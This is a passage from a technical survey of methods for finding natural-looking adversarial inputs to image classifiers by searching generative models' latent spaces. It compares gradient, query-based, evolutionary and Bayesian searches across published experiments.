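In the toy problem, the gradient points along −w everywhere, so a step of 0.5 against it raises w·z by exactly 0.5. Starting from w·z = 0, ten steps reach the adversarial region, and 99% of random starting points need 15 steps or fewer. Ten steps take about as much computing as 30 queries, whereas blind sampling needs 3.5 million. Even finite differences would need just 5,130 queries. The final vector is still plausible, because its length grows only from 22.6 to 23.2 and the lengths of random draws typically vary by 0.7. If the tester rescales z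 after each step, w·z is about 4.9 after ten steps and an eleventh crosses the boundary.

### Pictures that people still recognise

Song and colleagues used this kind of search to find pictures of one class, y, that a classifier assigns to a chosen wrong class, t. They minimised

−log C_t(G(z)) + (λ₁/n) Σ max(|z_i − z_i⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ log c_y(G(z)).

The first term falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong class. The second replaces the hard projection with a penalty on each coordinate's movement beyond ε. The third penalises pictures that c, an auxiliary classifier that comes with the GAN, no longer assigns to y. Song and colleagues hope that c and the tested classifier make largely unrelated mistakes. They left the third term out for handwritten digits.

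Each run in the main experiments had between 200 and 500 steps. If the classifier did not output t at the end, the program drew a new starting vector and repeated the search until it did. Every picture it returned therefore fooled the classifier, and the reported success rate is the share that crowd workers still assigned to the intended class. Against classifiers trained to resist pixel perturbations, this share was 85.2% for handwritten digits, 84.2% for house numbers and 91.1% for faces. Pixel attacks limited to small perturbations fooled the same classifiers 10.4%, 59.9% and 20.5% of the time, even though any wrong class counted as a success. Song and colleagues do not report the number of restarts, so the success rates describe the quality of the pictures but not the computation needed to find them.

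The pictures also looked more natural than those from strong pixel attacks. Workers asked to pick out the synthetic picture from a pair were right 76.8% of the time for latent attacks on one certified classifier, and 92.9% of the time for pixel attacks with a similar success rate. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so people could still tell many of the latent attacks from real data.

Song and colleagues explain their success with a linear argument. If the score changes roughly linearly with z, the attacker can push every coordinate slightly in the harmful direction, and the effects add up. In the toy problem, with w spread evenly over 512 coordinates, changing each by 0.22 covers a distance of 5. By this argument, extra dimensions help a search that follows the gradient.

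### More attributes, and a search that lost to chance

Joshi and colleagues tested this on photographs of faces. They backpropagated to a few attribute values of a generative model. Their loss was the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class, with negative values set to zero. (The printed formula reverses the two terms, which would make the loss zero for every correctly classified picture.) For comparison, they tried ten random settings of the attributes per photograph and kept the one with the worst result for the classifier.

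The gender classifier was right on 99.7% of ordinary test photographs. The table gives its accuracy on 500 photographs after each kind of search. Fader Networks and AttGAN are generative models that edit chosen attributes of a face.

| Attributes changed | Generative model | After gradient search | After ten random settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | Fader Network | 52% | 89% |
| Age | Fader Network | 35% | 96% |
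| Nose shape | Fader Network | 14% | 90% |
| Three at once (three sets) | Fader Network | 1–3% | 81–89% |
| Three in sequence (two sets) | Chained Fader Networks | 18–20% | 56–93% |
| Five at once | AttGAN | 70% | 33% |
| Six at once | AttGAN | 39% | 40% |

With Fader Networks, gradient search worked far better than trying ten random settings, and searching over three attributes at once worked better than searching over one. Joshi and colleagues saw the same trend in an artificial experiment with 100-pixel images. They restricted the attack's changes to a subspace of k dimensions, and accuracy fell as k grew.

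To see why with a flat boundary, suppose the tester in the toy problem can move z only along k randomly chosen directions out of 512. The projection of w onto those directions typically has length √(k/512), so the shortest distance to the boundary is 5 · √(512/k), which is 40 for k = 8, 10 for k = 128 and 5 for k = 512. Adding directions shortens the distance for a tester who knows the gradient, but doesn't help one who samples from the prior.

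With AttGAN, however, the gradient search had no clear advantage over random sampling. With five attributes, ten random settings fooled the classifier on two thirds of the photographs, while the gradient search fooled it on less than a third. With six, the two methods were about equal. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge one exception but don't explain it. Failures were clearly common in that space, so many gradient runs probably got stuck or ran out of steps. The methods also used different numbers of queries, with random sampling needing only ten per photograph.

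### How far the search has to go

In *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020) looked for the smallest latent change that alters a classifier's answer. Their latent spaces had 64 dimensions for handwritten digits and 511 for faces and for bedrooms and churches. They divided each latent vector z by √(1 + ε²), then ran projected descent in a ball around the shortened vector. As in multilevel splitting, shrinking z first keeps the result from becoming too long to be typical of the prior.

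To avoid poor local solutions, they restarted some searches from other points, each time reducing the ball's radius to the length of the best perturbation so far. They also tried DeepFool, which chooses its step lengths to reach the boundary quickly, but it often diverged in latent space.

With ε = 0.5, the shortest moves the gradient search found from a generated face to a failure averaged between 1.3 and 1.5 across five classifiers, while a typical latent vector has length 22.6. The classifiers misclassified between 1.8% and 5.1% of generated faces. At these error rates, the isoperimetric inequality implies that the average distance to the nearest failure is at most 1.7 to 2.1, depending on the classifier. For all five, the average distance found was about three quarters of this upper bound.

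This comparison is only approximate, because Buzhinsky and colleagues measure distance from the shortened vector, and shortening alone moves z by about 2.4, farther than the search does. Still, the inequality would explain one of their main findings, that on faces and scenes, classifiers that were more accurate on ordinary pictures had more distant latent failures, but resistance to pixel perturbations did not increase that distance.

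Buzhinsky and colleagues also say that their perturbations are perceptually smaller than those Zhao and colleagues found by sampling around a latent vector. Their evidence is a comparison with the pictures printed in the earlier paper. Those pictures came from a different generator, with 128 latent dimensions and smaller images. Without a test of both methods on the same classifier and generator, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from using gradients.

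Their results also show that a plausible latent vector can still produce a poor picture. With ε = 0.5, about half of the perturbed faces had visible artifacts, although their latent vectors were more likely under the prior than the original ones. The gradient passes through both the generator and the classifier, so following it can find weaknesses in either. A distorted face can lower the score just as well as a flawless one. Stronger shortening, with ε = 1, gave better pictures.

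### Five directions in StyleGAN

Restricting the search to changes with known meanings makes such artifacts less likely. In *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues varied pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses in StyleGAN's 512-dimensional intermediate space. They added Vᵀδ to a face's intermediate vector, where the rows of V are the directions for the five attributes and δ holds their coefficients. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to δ is V times the gradient with respect to the intermediate vector.

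A given distance may matter more in one direction than in another, so the allowed region is an ellipsoid:

Σ (δ_i/ε_i)² ≤ 1.

The limits ε_i are 0.8 for the smile, 0.2 for gender and 0.5 for the other three. To project a point onto the ellipsoid, the program replaces each δ_i with δ_i/(1 + λ/ε_i²) and finds the λ that puts the new point on the surface. This adds almost no computation to each step.

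Pérez and colleagues attacked 5,000 generated faces, using ten steps and ten restarts for each. The face recognition systems had to pick the right person out of 100,000. Accuracy fell to 84.9% for ArcFace and to 76.9% and 71.0% for two versions of FaceNet, so the attack succeeded on 15% to 29% of faces. Relative to the budget, the largest changes were to eyeglasses for all three systems.

These rates depend heavily on the chosen limits, which Pérez and colleagues set by eye from StyleGAN's images. When they made the ellipsoid eight times as wide, ArcFace's accuracy fell to 4.1%, but some of the larger changes may have turned the face into another person's.

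Pérez and colleagues also ran FAB, a gradient method that seeks the smallest change that fools the system. They report that it fooled all three systems on all 5,000 faces, but only 3, 10 and 13 of its changes lay within the ellipsoid, where projected descent had found about 750, 1,150 and 1,450. For hundreds of faces, FAB therefore returned a large change when a much smaller one would have fooled the system. This may be because it tried only ten wrong identities per face, since trying all of them would have taken too much computation. A tester who had run only FAB would have concluded that the systems were almost perfectly robust within the ellipsoid.

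Pérez and colleagues kept to GANs partly because diffusion models take more computing. A backward pass to the starting noise goes through every denoising step, and the program must store or recompute the intermediate results. The computing required grows with the number of steps, not the number of coordinates. Zhou and colleagues successfully used gradients to search 16,384 noise coordinates, although their target was a detector, so they had no class label to preserve.

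### Flat scores and dead ends

A gradient is useful only if the score has a measurable slope, and a very confident classifier may not provide one. With two classes, the confidence is C = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), where a is the lead of the correct class before the network converts its outputs to probabilities. The chain rule then includes the factor

dC/da = C(1 − C).

For a = 20 this is about 2×10⁻⁹, but in 32-bit arithmetic C rounds to 1 and the result is exactly zero. The gradient then has length zero, so dividing it by its length doesn't help.

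Suppose a = 4(5 − w·z) in the toy problem. The score a still falls steadily as w·z grows, but the computed value of C doesn't change until w·z reaches about 0.7, so three quarters of random starting points would never move. Descending on a instead of C avoids this problem because a has the same slope everywhere. Buzhinsky and colleagues similarly descend on the lead over the best rival class. Song and colleagues' term −log C_t also works, because its slope is steepest when the confidence in the wrong class is near zero.

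Changing the loss does not remove local minima, where every small move raises the score even though the model has not failed. It also does not help with narrow semantic traps if the lead stays flat until just before the model fails. The usual remedy is to restart from another random vector.

Gradient search with restarts works like blind sampling, except that a random draw succeeds whenever descent from it leads to a failure. If a share s of starting points succeeds and each run takes T steps, the search takes T/s steps on average, or about as much computing as 3T/s queries. In the toy problem with a usable slope, every starting point succeeds, so s is 1.

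This comes to about 180 queries with the 50 steps per run and 82% success rate of Zhou and colleagues' search. Blind sampling takes 1/p queries, which is fewer whenever more than about 0.55% of draws fail. Gradients therefore save the most queries when failures are rare but easy to reach by descent. Failures were common with AttGAN's five attributes, and ten random settings did better than gradient descent.

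### Renderers and their derivatives

Backpropagation needs a derivative at every stage between z and the score, and an ordinary renderer may not supply one. It colours each pixel according to the surface visible at the pixel's centre. If a black square on a white background moves by a hundredth of a pixel, usually no pixel changes, so the derivative is zero. When an edge passes a pixel's centre, the pixel jumps from white to black, and its colour has no derivative at that point. A lamp's brightness causes less trouble because the colours change gradually with it.

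A differentiable renderer replaces these jumps with gradual changes or supplies approximate derivatives. The gradient is therefore that of a slightly different function from the one under test. Near a sharp edge or a partly hidden object, it may point in a direction that doesn't lower the score of the original renderer's image. Testers can guard against this by rendering every new setting with the original renderer and rejecting steps that don't lower the score.

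Finite differences use the original renderer throughout, but their accuracy depends on the size of the change. A change that is too small moves no edge past a pixel centre and gives a gradient estimate of zero, while one that is too large can skip a narrow region of failures.

Alcorn and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (With) a Pose*, tested image classifiers on 3D objects in unusual poses. According to VITAlab's summary, *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), the search varies an object's rotation and translation to find a pose that the classifier assigns to a chosen wrong class. Six numbers describe such a pose, so estimating a gradient by finite differences takes only seven queries, and a differentiable renderer saves little.

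The classifiers misclassified 97% of all poses of objects that they readily recognised in the usual pose. A random pose therefore nearly always fools the classifier, so a gradient is useful mainly for reaching a particular wrong label or finding the smallest rotation that causes an error.

Of the poses that fooled the classifier Inception-v3, 99.9% also fooled the classifier AlexNet and 99.4% also fooled ResNet-50. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because two classifiers that each fail on 97% of poses would share most of their failures by chance. Transfer to an object detector was lower, at 75.5%.

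A tester without access to a model's gradients could, in principle, search on a substitute model and try the results on the real one. Song and colleagues' latent attacks transferred much less well than these poses. Other digit classifiers still classified 77% to 95% of the attack images correctly.

### Do gradients struggle in latent spaces?

Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, argue that gradient-based methods often struggle in a GAN's latent space because it has many dimensions and no clear structure to guide the search. They add that these methods depend on the starting point, can get stuck in local optima and do not apply to functions without derivatives. They therefore prefer evolutionary search, which needs only queries.

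Their experiments, in latent spaces of 100 and 80 dimensions, do not test this argument because they compare the algorithm only with a multistart local search, which doesn't use gradients either. The argument's claim about dimension also fits poorly with the other evidence. Buzhinsky and colleagues found short perturbations in 511 dimensions and Zhou and colleagues found failures in 16,384, while the gradient search that did clearly worse than random sampling adjusted only five attributes.

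The other objections are better founded. Song and colleagues' program needs built-in restarts, FAB missed hundreds of nearby failures, and many simulators provide no derivatives. Nesmachnow and Toutouh are also right that it isn't obvious which directions in a latent space are useful, but the gradient still supplies a local direction to follow. Whether that direction leads to a failure depends more on the shape of the score than on the number of coordinates. A fair test would give both methods the same generator, classifier and computing time.

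### One run returns one point

A successful gradient run produces only one failure, and further runs may produce the same one. Song and colleagues added the penalty for moving away from z₀ partly for this reason, warning that without it the search "may always converge to the same example for each class".

The way a tester keeps z plausible can therefore determine how varied the results are. In the toy problem, runs that stay close to different starting points end at different places along the boundary. If the tester instead looks for the failure with the highest prior density, every run ends at 5w. That vector has length 5, far less than the 22.6 of a typical draw, so this failure is unlike nearly all others.

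The share of runs that end in a region doesn't measure how common that kind of failure is. Suppose the toy problem has a second adversarial region at w·z ≤ −8, and the score falls towards whichever boundary is nearer. The 6.7% of starting points with w·z below −1.5 then lead to the second region, but only about two in a billion failures among random draws lie there. Gradient search is therefore good at finding rare regions that a sampler would miss, but it can't be used to estimate the failure probability without a correction.

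A run that stops at its first failure also ends just past the boundary. In the toy problem, a tester who reaches w·z = 5.1 knows that this one picture fools the model, but not that every picture farther along w does too, or that z can change freely in the other 511 directions.

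## Searching with queries alone

Many systems give a tester only outputs, not gradients. A commercial image service may return only a label and a confidence score, and some classifiers, such as random forests, have no gradient to compute. The tester can then only choose a latent vector, look at the result and decide where to query next.

### Random search around a picture

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, look for the failure nearest to a given picture x using only the classifier's label. They train a GAN and then an inverter I, a network that maps a picture back to a latent vector. The inverter's training keeps G(I(x)) close to x and I(G(z)) close to z. The search then tries to minimise

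‖z − I(x)‖, subject to G(z) receiving a different label from x.

Their simpler method, iterative stochastic search, draws N random points from a thin shell around I(x) and queries each one. If no label changes, it moves outwards by Δr to the next shell. It stops at the first shell where it finds any failures and returns the one closest to I(x). For images, Zhao and colleagues set N to 5,000 and Δr to 0.01.

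Their second method, hybrid shrinking search, starts wide and works inwards:

1. Set an inner distance l of 0 and a large outer distance r.
2. Query N random points whose distances from I(x) lie between l and r.
3. If some of them change the label, move r in to the closest one and reset l to 0. If none does, move l halfway to r, so that the next N points cover half the range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the gap between l and r is smaller than Δr.
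5. Search thin shells just inside r, moving r in whenever a closer failure turns up, and stop after a fixed number of empty shells in a row.

The latent spaces had 64 dimensions for handwritten digits, 128 for photographs of churches and towers, and 100 for sentences. Zhao and colleagues report that the hybrid search is about four times as fast as the iterative one and gives similar results.

Both methods still need many queries. For LeNet, a small neural network that classifies digits, the average distance to the failure found was 1.61, about a fifth of the length of a typical latent vector. The iterative search has to go through 161 shells to reach that distance, which takes about 800,000 queries. The other method needs about a quarter as many, which is still 200,000. LeNet gets 1.3% of test digits wrong, so if it does about as badly on generated digits, blind sampling would find some failure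 in fewer than 80 draws on average. The two searches need more queries because they look for a failure close to one chosen picture.

Even so, the failure it finds may not be very close to the starting point, because random directions are nearly perpendicular to the shortest route and the search overshoots. If the boundary is flat and the space has 64 dimensions, the iterative search with these settings typically stops about twice as far out as the nearest failure. This may partly explain why Buzhinsky and colleagues' gradient search seemed to find smaller changes. In the toy problem, the nearest failure to a starting point at w·z = 0 is 5 away, but the search typically stops about 24 away after 12 million queries, whereas blind draws from the prior need only 3.5 million queries to find a failure.

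Zhao and colleagues also ran a pilot study with 20 digits and 13 responses to each question. People judged that 88% of the pictures that fooled a random forest and 71% of those that fooled LeNet looked handwritten. In 78% of comparisons, they found the changes more natural than those made by the fast gradient sign method, a standard pixel attack. The results for photographs are harder to interpret. To change the classifier's answer from "church" to "tower", the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings or changed a tree into a tower, so "tower" may well be the right answer for some of these pictures.

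### Estimating a gradient from scores

A tester who sees confidences as well as labels can estimate the gradient by finite differences, at a cost of n + 1 queries, or 513 in the toy problem. Another way is to change all the coordinates at once. Let u be a vector of n independent standard Gaussian numbers and h a small step size, and take

g = u · (f(z + hu) − f(z)) / h.

For small h, the quotient is the slope in direction u, and g equals the gradient on average. Each estimate g takes only two queries but is mostly noise, since its mean squared length is n + 2 times the true gradient's squared length. Averaging b estimates leaves a mean squared error of (n + 1)/b times the gradient's squared length. With 513 directions in 512 dimensions, the error is about as large as the gradient. Random directions save queries only because the tester can move before the estimate is accurate.

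Suppose the tester in the toy problem picks a random direction, measures the slope along it and moves z by 0.5 whichever way lowers the score. On average, each step brings z 0.018 closer to the boundary. Covering a distance of 5 takes about 284 steps, or 570 queries, and z also drifts about 8 sideways. Smaller steps reduce this drift but require more queries. To limit the drift to 5, the tester needs about 1,600 queries in 512 dimensions and about 24 in eight dimensions. For a given amount of drift, the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to n.

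Finite differences need only one set of 513 queries here, because the toy problem's gradient never changes direction. Either way, the number of queries grows with the number of dimensions, which a white-box search avoids.

Two well-known attacks work this way. NES (natural evolution strategies) averages estimates taken in random directions. SignHunter tries to learn only whether each slope is positive or negative, by flipping the signs of whole groups of coordinates. Neither works when the score stays the same over the distance tested, so a tester who sees only labels has to start at a boundary or use random search.

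### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of latent vectors and doesn't estimate a gradient. Nesmachnow and Toutouh start from 50 or 100 random vectors and run 400 generations. In each generation, the program picks parents by taking the best of three vectors at a time, swaps blocks of coordinates between parents, and adds Gaussian noise to some of them.

They tried two measures of fitness. The first is 1 minus the classifier's highest confidence in any class, so it rewards general uncertainty. The second is

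(1 − |p₁ − p₂|) + (1 − C_y(G(z))),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest confidences and C_y(G(z)) is the confidence in the correct class. It rewards near-ties and low confidence in the right answer.

With the second measure, 35% of all the digits generated during the search fooled the classifier, compared with 24% with the first. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the shares were 75% and 58%. With the same number of evaluations, the evolutionary search found about 28% more failures than a multistart local search on digits, and 36% more on photographs.

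These totals can be misleading because they count every misclassified picture produced during the search, including close variants of earlier ones. For the digit 3, the second fitness measure produced 108,399 failures and the first produced 58,512, but the classifier mistook the 3s for only four other digits in the larger set and for six in the smaller one. The larger set contained no 3s that the classifier read as a 0 or a 7.

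Nesmachnow and Toutouh list diversity as a requirement but don't measure it. They also say that people would classify all the generated images correctly, but they don't describe how anyone checked more than a million of them. Neither fitness measure penalises vectors that are far from the prior, so some of the failures may be poor-quality images.

### Searching along a line

Some methods avoid the problem of dimension by searching along a single line. In Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, the line comes from truncation, a common way of making StyleGAN's pictures more typical. Truncation pulls the intermediate vector w′ towards the average vector w̄:

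w′_new = w̄ + ψ(w′ − w̄).

Setting ψ = 1 leaves the picture unchanged, and lower values make it more typical and less varied. The truncation-only search lowers ψ in steps from 1 until the classifier's label changes. The other search, code mixing, first truncates the vector, then blends some of its layers with those of a rival class, using binary search to find the smallest blend that changes the label. Each step halves the interval, so ten steps locate the change to within a thousandth of the line's length, whatever n is.

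Merabishvili and colleagues collected 25 label changes for each setting, and two people judged whether each picture still showed the original class. The table gives the share of starting vectors that led to a failure the judges accepted.

| Data set | Mixing, no truncation | Mixing, best truncation setting | Truncation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 2.2% | 9.3% | 3.8% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 5.3% | 13.0% | 26.8% |
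| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 4.7% | 13.5% | 6.0% |

According to the abstract, mixing detects more faults than truncation alone. This holds for the best settings on two data sets, but on Fashion MNIST truncation alone did twice as well. The comparison also counts starting vectors rather than queries, and mixing uses many more queries per vector because it tries several rival classes and runs a binary search for each. Each setting has only 25 cases, so small differences are weak evidence.

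On CIFAR-10, the strongest truncation nearly tripled the yield of mixing but reduced the average perceptual distance between accepted pictures from 0.424 to 0.338. On MNIST, the setting that adjusts ψ separately for each starting vector gave both the highest yield and the most varied failures, so a higher yield doesn't always mean less variety.

A line search can find only the failures on its line. In the toy problem, truncation multiplies w·z by ψ, which brings it closer to zero. A passing picture with w·z below 5 therefore never becomes a failure, whatever ψ the tester tries.

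### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the scores of all earlier queries. The model gives a predicted score μ(z) and an uncertainty σ(z) at every point z. An acquisition function combines the two, for example by adding a multiple of σ to μ when the aim is a high score. The next query is the point where this function is largest. When each query takes minutes, the extra calculation is usually worthwhile.

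The model has to assume how quickly the score can change. A common choice makes the correlation between the scores at two points

exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²),

where ℓ is the length scale. With ℓ = 5, typical draws from a three-dimensional Gaussian have a correlation of about 0.9, so each query says a lot about the rest of the space. In 512 dimensions, where draws are 32 apart, the correlation is about 10⁻⁹. The model then learns almost nothing about a new draw from the earlier ones, and its uncertainty is nearly the same everywhere. A length scale of 32 brings the correlation back to 0.6, but the model can no longer represent narrow regions of failure.

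The acquisition function also becomes harder to maximise as n grows, and the time to fit an ordinary Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of queries. In Hamdi and colleagues' detection tests, which used eight parameters, Bayesian optimisation already performed worse than BBGAN.

The BayesOpt attack tries to get around this by dividing the space into lower-dimensional pieces, each with its own model. Gibson and colleagues ran it against several image classifiers with a budget of 650 queries. On one ImageNet classifier, two of its 20 runs reached a 12-hour limit after about 490 and 585 queries without finding a failure. No ATLAS run took more than 37 minutes, and no NES or SignHunter run took more than two minutes.

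### How ATLAS maps an adversarial set

ATLAS also uses Gaussian processes, but to learn where the whole adversarial set lies. Gibson and colleagues search a box around the centre of a class-conditional generator's latent space. They score each point by subtracting the highest logit among the other classes from the logit of the wrong target class. A score of zero or more counts as a failure. The tester can compute the score from the network's output probabilities alone, because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding logits.

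In the tests on artificial functions, the program sets aside 112 of its 650 queries for points drawn uniformly from the space. It then repeats these steps:

1. Fit a global model to all the scores collected so far, leaving out the 112 reserved points.
2. Fit a second model to the global model's errors on the reserved points, and subtract the predicted error from the global model.
3. Choose the centres of two boundary regions and two interior regions, with a bonus for centres that are far apart.
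4. Fit a local model in each region, correct it in a similar way and use it to choose the next queries there.
5. Add the results to the data and return to step 1.

Each region is a small box, which the paper calls a trust region. Let μ be the corrected prediction and σ its uncertainty. Boundary centres maximise

cβσ − |μ|,

which favours uncertain points whose predicted score is close to the threshold of zero. Interior centres maximise

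βσ + βσP(1 − P) + vP, with P = Φ(μ/σ),

where P is the model's probability that the point is a failure. The weights c, β and v set the balance between uncertainty and the prediction. Boundary queries help the model tell failures from passes, while interior queries collect examples that fail by a wide margin.

In many dimensions, a box with a small volume can still be wide. In the 50-dimensional tests, each trust region had a volume of 0.1. If every axis has length 1, such a box covers 95% of each axis, so it is hardly local. In 100 dimensions, Gibson and colleagues instead used boxes that cover half of each axis, with a volume of about 8×10⁻³¹.

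### Finding many failures and still missing most of the set

Nobody knows the full adversarial set of a real classifier, so Gibson and colleagues measured coverage on three artificial functions, with failures in 5% of the space. Recall is the share of the true adversarial set that the final model marks as failing. As the number of dimensions rose from 10 to 100, ATLAS's recall fell from 64% to 21% on the Ackley function, from 51% to 19% on Rastrigin and from 79% to 41% on Rosenbrock. The budget and the failure probability were the same in every test, so the extra dimensions themselves made the set harder to learn.

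They also ran ATLAS with only one kind of trust region. The next table gives the results in 100 dimensions.

| Function | Regions used | Queries that failed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley | Interior only | 86% | 22% | 60% |
| Ackley | Boundary only | 48% | 14% | 69% |
| Ackley | Both | 52% | 21% | 61% |
| Rastrigin | Interior only | 91% | 0.6% | 83% |
| Rastrigin | Boundary only | 1.5% | 16% | 67% |
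| Rastrigin | Both | 50% | 19% | 53% |
| Rosenbrock | Interior only | 91% | 0.8% | 95% |
| Rosenbrock | Boundary only | 22% | 63% | 45% |
| Rosenbrock | Both | 48% | 41% | 55% |

On Rastrigin and Rosenbrock, the interior-only version found by far the most failures, yet its model identified less than 1% of the adversarial set. On Rastrigin, only 1.5% of the boundary-only version's queries (about eight) found failures, but it produced a much better model of where failures lie. An earlier method, TRLSE, showed the same pattern on Rosenbrock, where 66% of its queries found failures but its recall was zero.

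ATLAS had higher recall than TRLSE and another earlier method, AP2L, in all nine combinations of function and dimension, but usually lower precision. Gibson and colleagues prefer this trade-off for a security audit, where missing a failure is worse than a false alarm. Some of the recall advantage depends on tuning the weights to each function. With one default setting, ATLAS's recall on the 100-dimensional Rastrigin function fell from 19% to 3.5%, below AP2L's 15%. It still had the highest recall in the other eight cases.

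### Count and spread on image classifiers

In the image tests, each method had 650 queries for each of 20 pairs of source and target classes. The latent space had 32 dimensions for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Gibson and colleagues don't state the number for ImageNet, but the average distance between failures found by uniform sampling suggests about 120.

They measured how evenly the failures were spread using spacing, the average distance from a failure to its nearest other failure divided by the average distance between all pairs of failures. Values near zero mean tight clusters. Each table cell gives the average number of failures followed by the spacing. "Robust" marks a classifier trained to resist pixel perturbations.

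| Classifier | ATLAS | NES | SignHunter | Uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 174; 0.63 | 226; 0.58 | 255; 0.27 | 1; 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72; 0.63 | 94; 0.57 | 257; 0.27 | 5; 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 203; 0.57 | 283; 0.52 | 307; 0.24 | 11; 0.87 |
| ImageNet | 86; 0.65 | 176; 0.63 | 184; 0.31 | 19; 0.93 |
| ImageNet, robust | 115; 0.55 | 145; 0.61 | 195; 0.26 | 15; 0.93 |

SignHunter found the most failures on every classifier, but they lay in tight clusters. Uniform sampling found the fewest and had the highest spacing, largely because it found so few. If a method finds only two failures, its spacing is exactly 1 wherever they are. Points scattered at random through a 32-dimensional cube have a spacing of about 0.9 for five points and about 0.7 for 200. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the spacing of ATLAS's failures is therefore fairly close to that of the same number of randomly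 scattered points.

The case for ATLAS is weaker against NES. On both ImageNet classifiers, NES found more failures with about the same spacing, but they covered a smaller region. The average distance between them was 2.4, compared with 3.3 and 3.8 for ATLAS, which suggests that NES mostly explored the area around its starting point. Gibson and colleagues also measured how evenly the failures' scores were distributed. ATLAS did best on four of the five classifiers, but its lead over the runner-up was small compared with the variation between class pairs.

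One failure can fit many explanations, and a spread-out collection of failures can help narrow them down. For example, all the recovered stingray pictures that an ImageNet classifier labeled as great white sharks showed open ocean. Gibson and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on the sea more than on the shark's body.

These tests don't show how ATLAS performs when failures are rare. Uniform sampling found failures at rates between about 0.2% and 3%, thousands of times the rate in the toy problem. If failures were as rare as in the toy problem, ATLAS would have to rely on scores that change gradually as the search approaches the boundary.

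The toy problem does have such scores, and a tester with a suitable model could use them to map the whole adversarial set without finding any failures. If the tester sees a lead of 4(5 − w·z), then 513 random queries give 513 linear equations, enough to solve for w and the boundary exactly. The chance that any of those queries is a failure is about 0.015%. This works only because the tester correctly assumed that the lead is linear in z.

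## Growing a box around an adversarial point

A gradient or query search usually ends with one picture that the model gets wrong. The tester may then want to know how far each parameter can change before the model gets the picture right again. To describe the region around a point, Hamdi and Ghanem start with a tiny box around it, treat the box's lower and upper limits as the unknowns, and move each limit outwards until the score changes. The final box needs only 2n numbers for n parameters, or 16 for eight parameters.

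### The region operator

Let S be the 3D shape being rendered and u₀ the starting point. Hamdi and Ghanem define an operator that takes the score f, the shape and the starting point, and returns a box:

Φ_robust(f, S, u₀) = {u : a ≤ u ≤ b}, with E[f(u)] ≥ 1 − ε_m and Var[f(u)] ≤ ε_v.

The box must contain u₀, and the mean and variance are those of the score at a uniformly random point in the box. The thresholds ε_m and ε_v are small, so a robust box is one where the classifier is confident nearly everywhere. To get adversarial boxes, they swap f for 1 − f:

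Φ_adv(f, S, u₀) = Φ_robust(1 − f, S, u₀).

A method that grows robust boxes can therefore also grow adversarial ones without further work. The published minimum variance for adversarial boxes contradicts this rule and would reject the clearest case, a box where the score is zero everywhere. The inequality is presumably a misprint.

If the score is continuous and close to 1 at u₀, every sufficiently small box around u₀ meets the definition. The loss that the program minimises determines which box it returns, but none of the three losses that Hamdi and Ghanem propose contains ε_m or ε_v. A tester who wants a box that meets the definition therefore has to check the mean and variance afterwards.

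### The one-dimensional rule

With a single parameter, the box is an interval from a to b. A natural aim is to maximize the area under the score f, ∫f(u)du from a to b. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this area changes at the rate f(b) as b increases and −f(a) as a increases. Since f is positive, moving either edge outwards always adds area, so the interval grows forever. Hamdi and Ghanem prove this for a constant score.

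Their "naive" method adds a penalty on the width:

L(a, b) = −∫f(u)du + (λ/2)(b − a)².

The derivatives are

∂L/∂a = f(a) − λ(b − a) and ∂L/∂b = −f(b) + λ(b − a).

Gradient descent with step size η moves b outwards by η(f(b) − λ(b − a)), and moves a outwards by the same expression with f(a) in place of f(b). Both edges stop when

f(a) = f(b) = λ(b − a).

The score is at most 1, so λ(b − a) is at most 1 and the width of the final interval cannot exceed 1/λ.

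Hamdi and Ghanem set λ to 0.1, which limits the width to 10. If they measured angles in degrees, as their step size suggests, the naive method can't find a region wider than 10 of the 360 degrees around an object. This would explain why they observed that it finds smaller regions than the other methods and that its result depends on the starting point. Where the score is 1 over a wide range, every interval of width 10 within that range is a stopping point.

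The same limit applies to adversarial intervals. Suppose the score is zero over 30 degrees and rises to 1 over another 5 degrees on each side. With λ = 0.1, the naive method returns only 10 of the 30 degrees. With λ = 0.02, the limit is 50 degrees, and the edges stop 33.3 degrees apart, where the score is rising. So choosing λ well requires knowing roughly how wide the region is. Hamdi and Ghanem tried values until the method detected some regions they already knew to be robust.

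### Comparing the box with its surroundings

The other two losses compare the interval with a thin border around it. The outer limits are

A = a − α(b − a)/2 and B = b + α(b − a)/2,

with α = 0.05, so the border on each side is 2.5% as wide as the interval. The aim is a high score inside and a low score in the border, much as one might look for the beginning and end of an action in a video.

The black-box version subtracts the inner area from the border area:

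L = ∫_A^B f(u)du − 2∫_a^b f(u)du.

Since A and B both move when b moves, the derivative for the upper edge is

∂L/∂b = (1 + α/2)f(B) + (α/2)f(A) − 2f(b),

and the one for the lower edge is its mirror image. Where the score is 1 at all these points, the edge moves outwards by 0.95η per step, however wide the interval already is. It slows down as the score at the edge approaches zero, and it stops earlier if the score just outside is about twice the score at the edge. An edge that enters a trap therefore stays there, because the score rises again on the far side.

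The white-box version weights the two areas differently and lets the border shrink to nothing, so that the difference between f(B) and f(b) becomes a slope:

∂L/∂b = (β/2)[(b − a)f′(b) + f(a)] − (1 − β/2)f(b),

∂L/∂a = (β/2)[(b − a)f′(a) − f(b)] + (1 − β/2)f(a).

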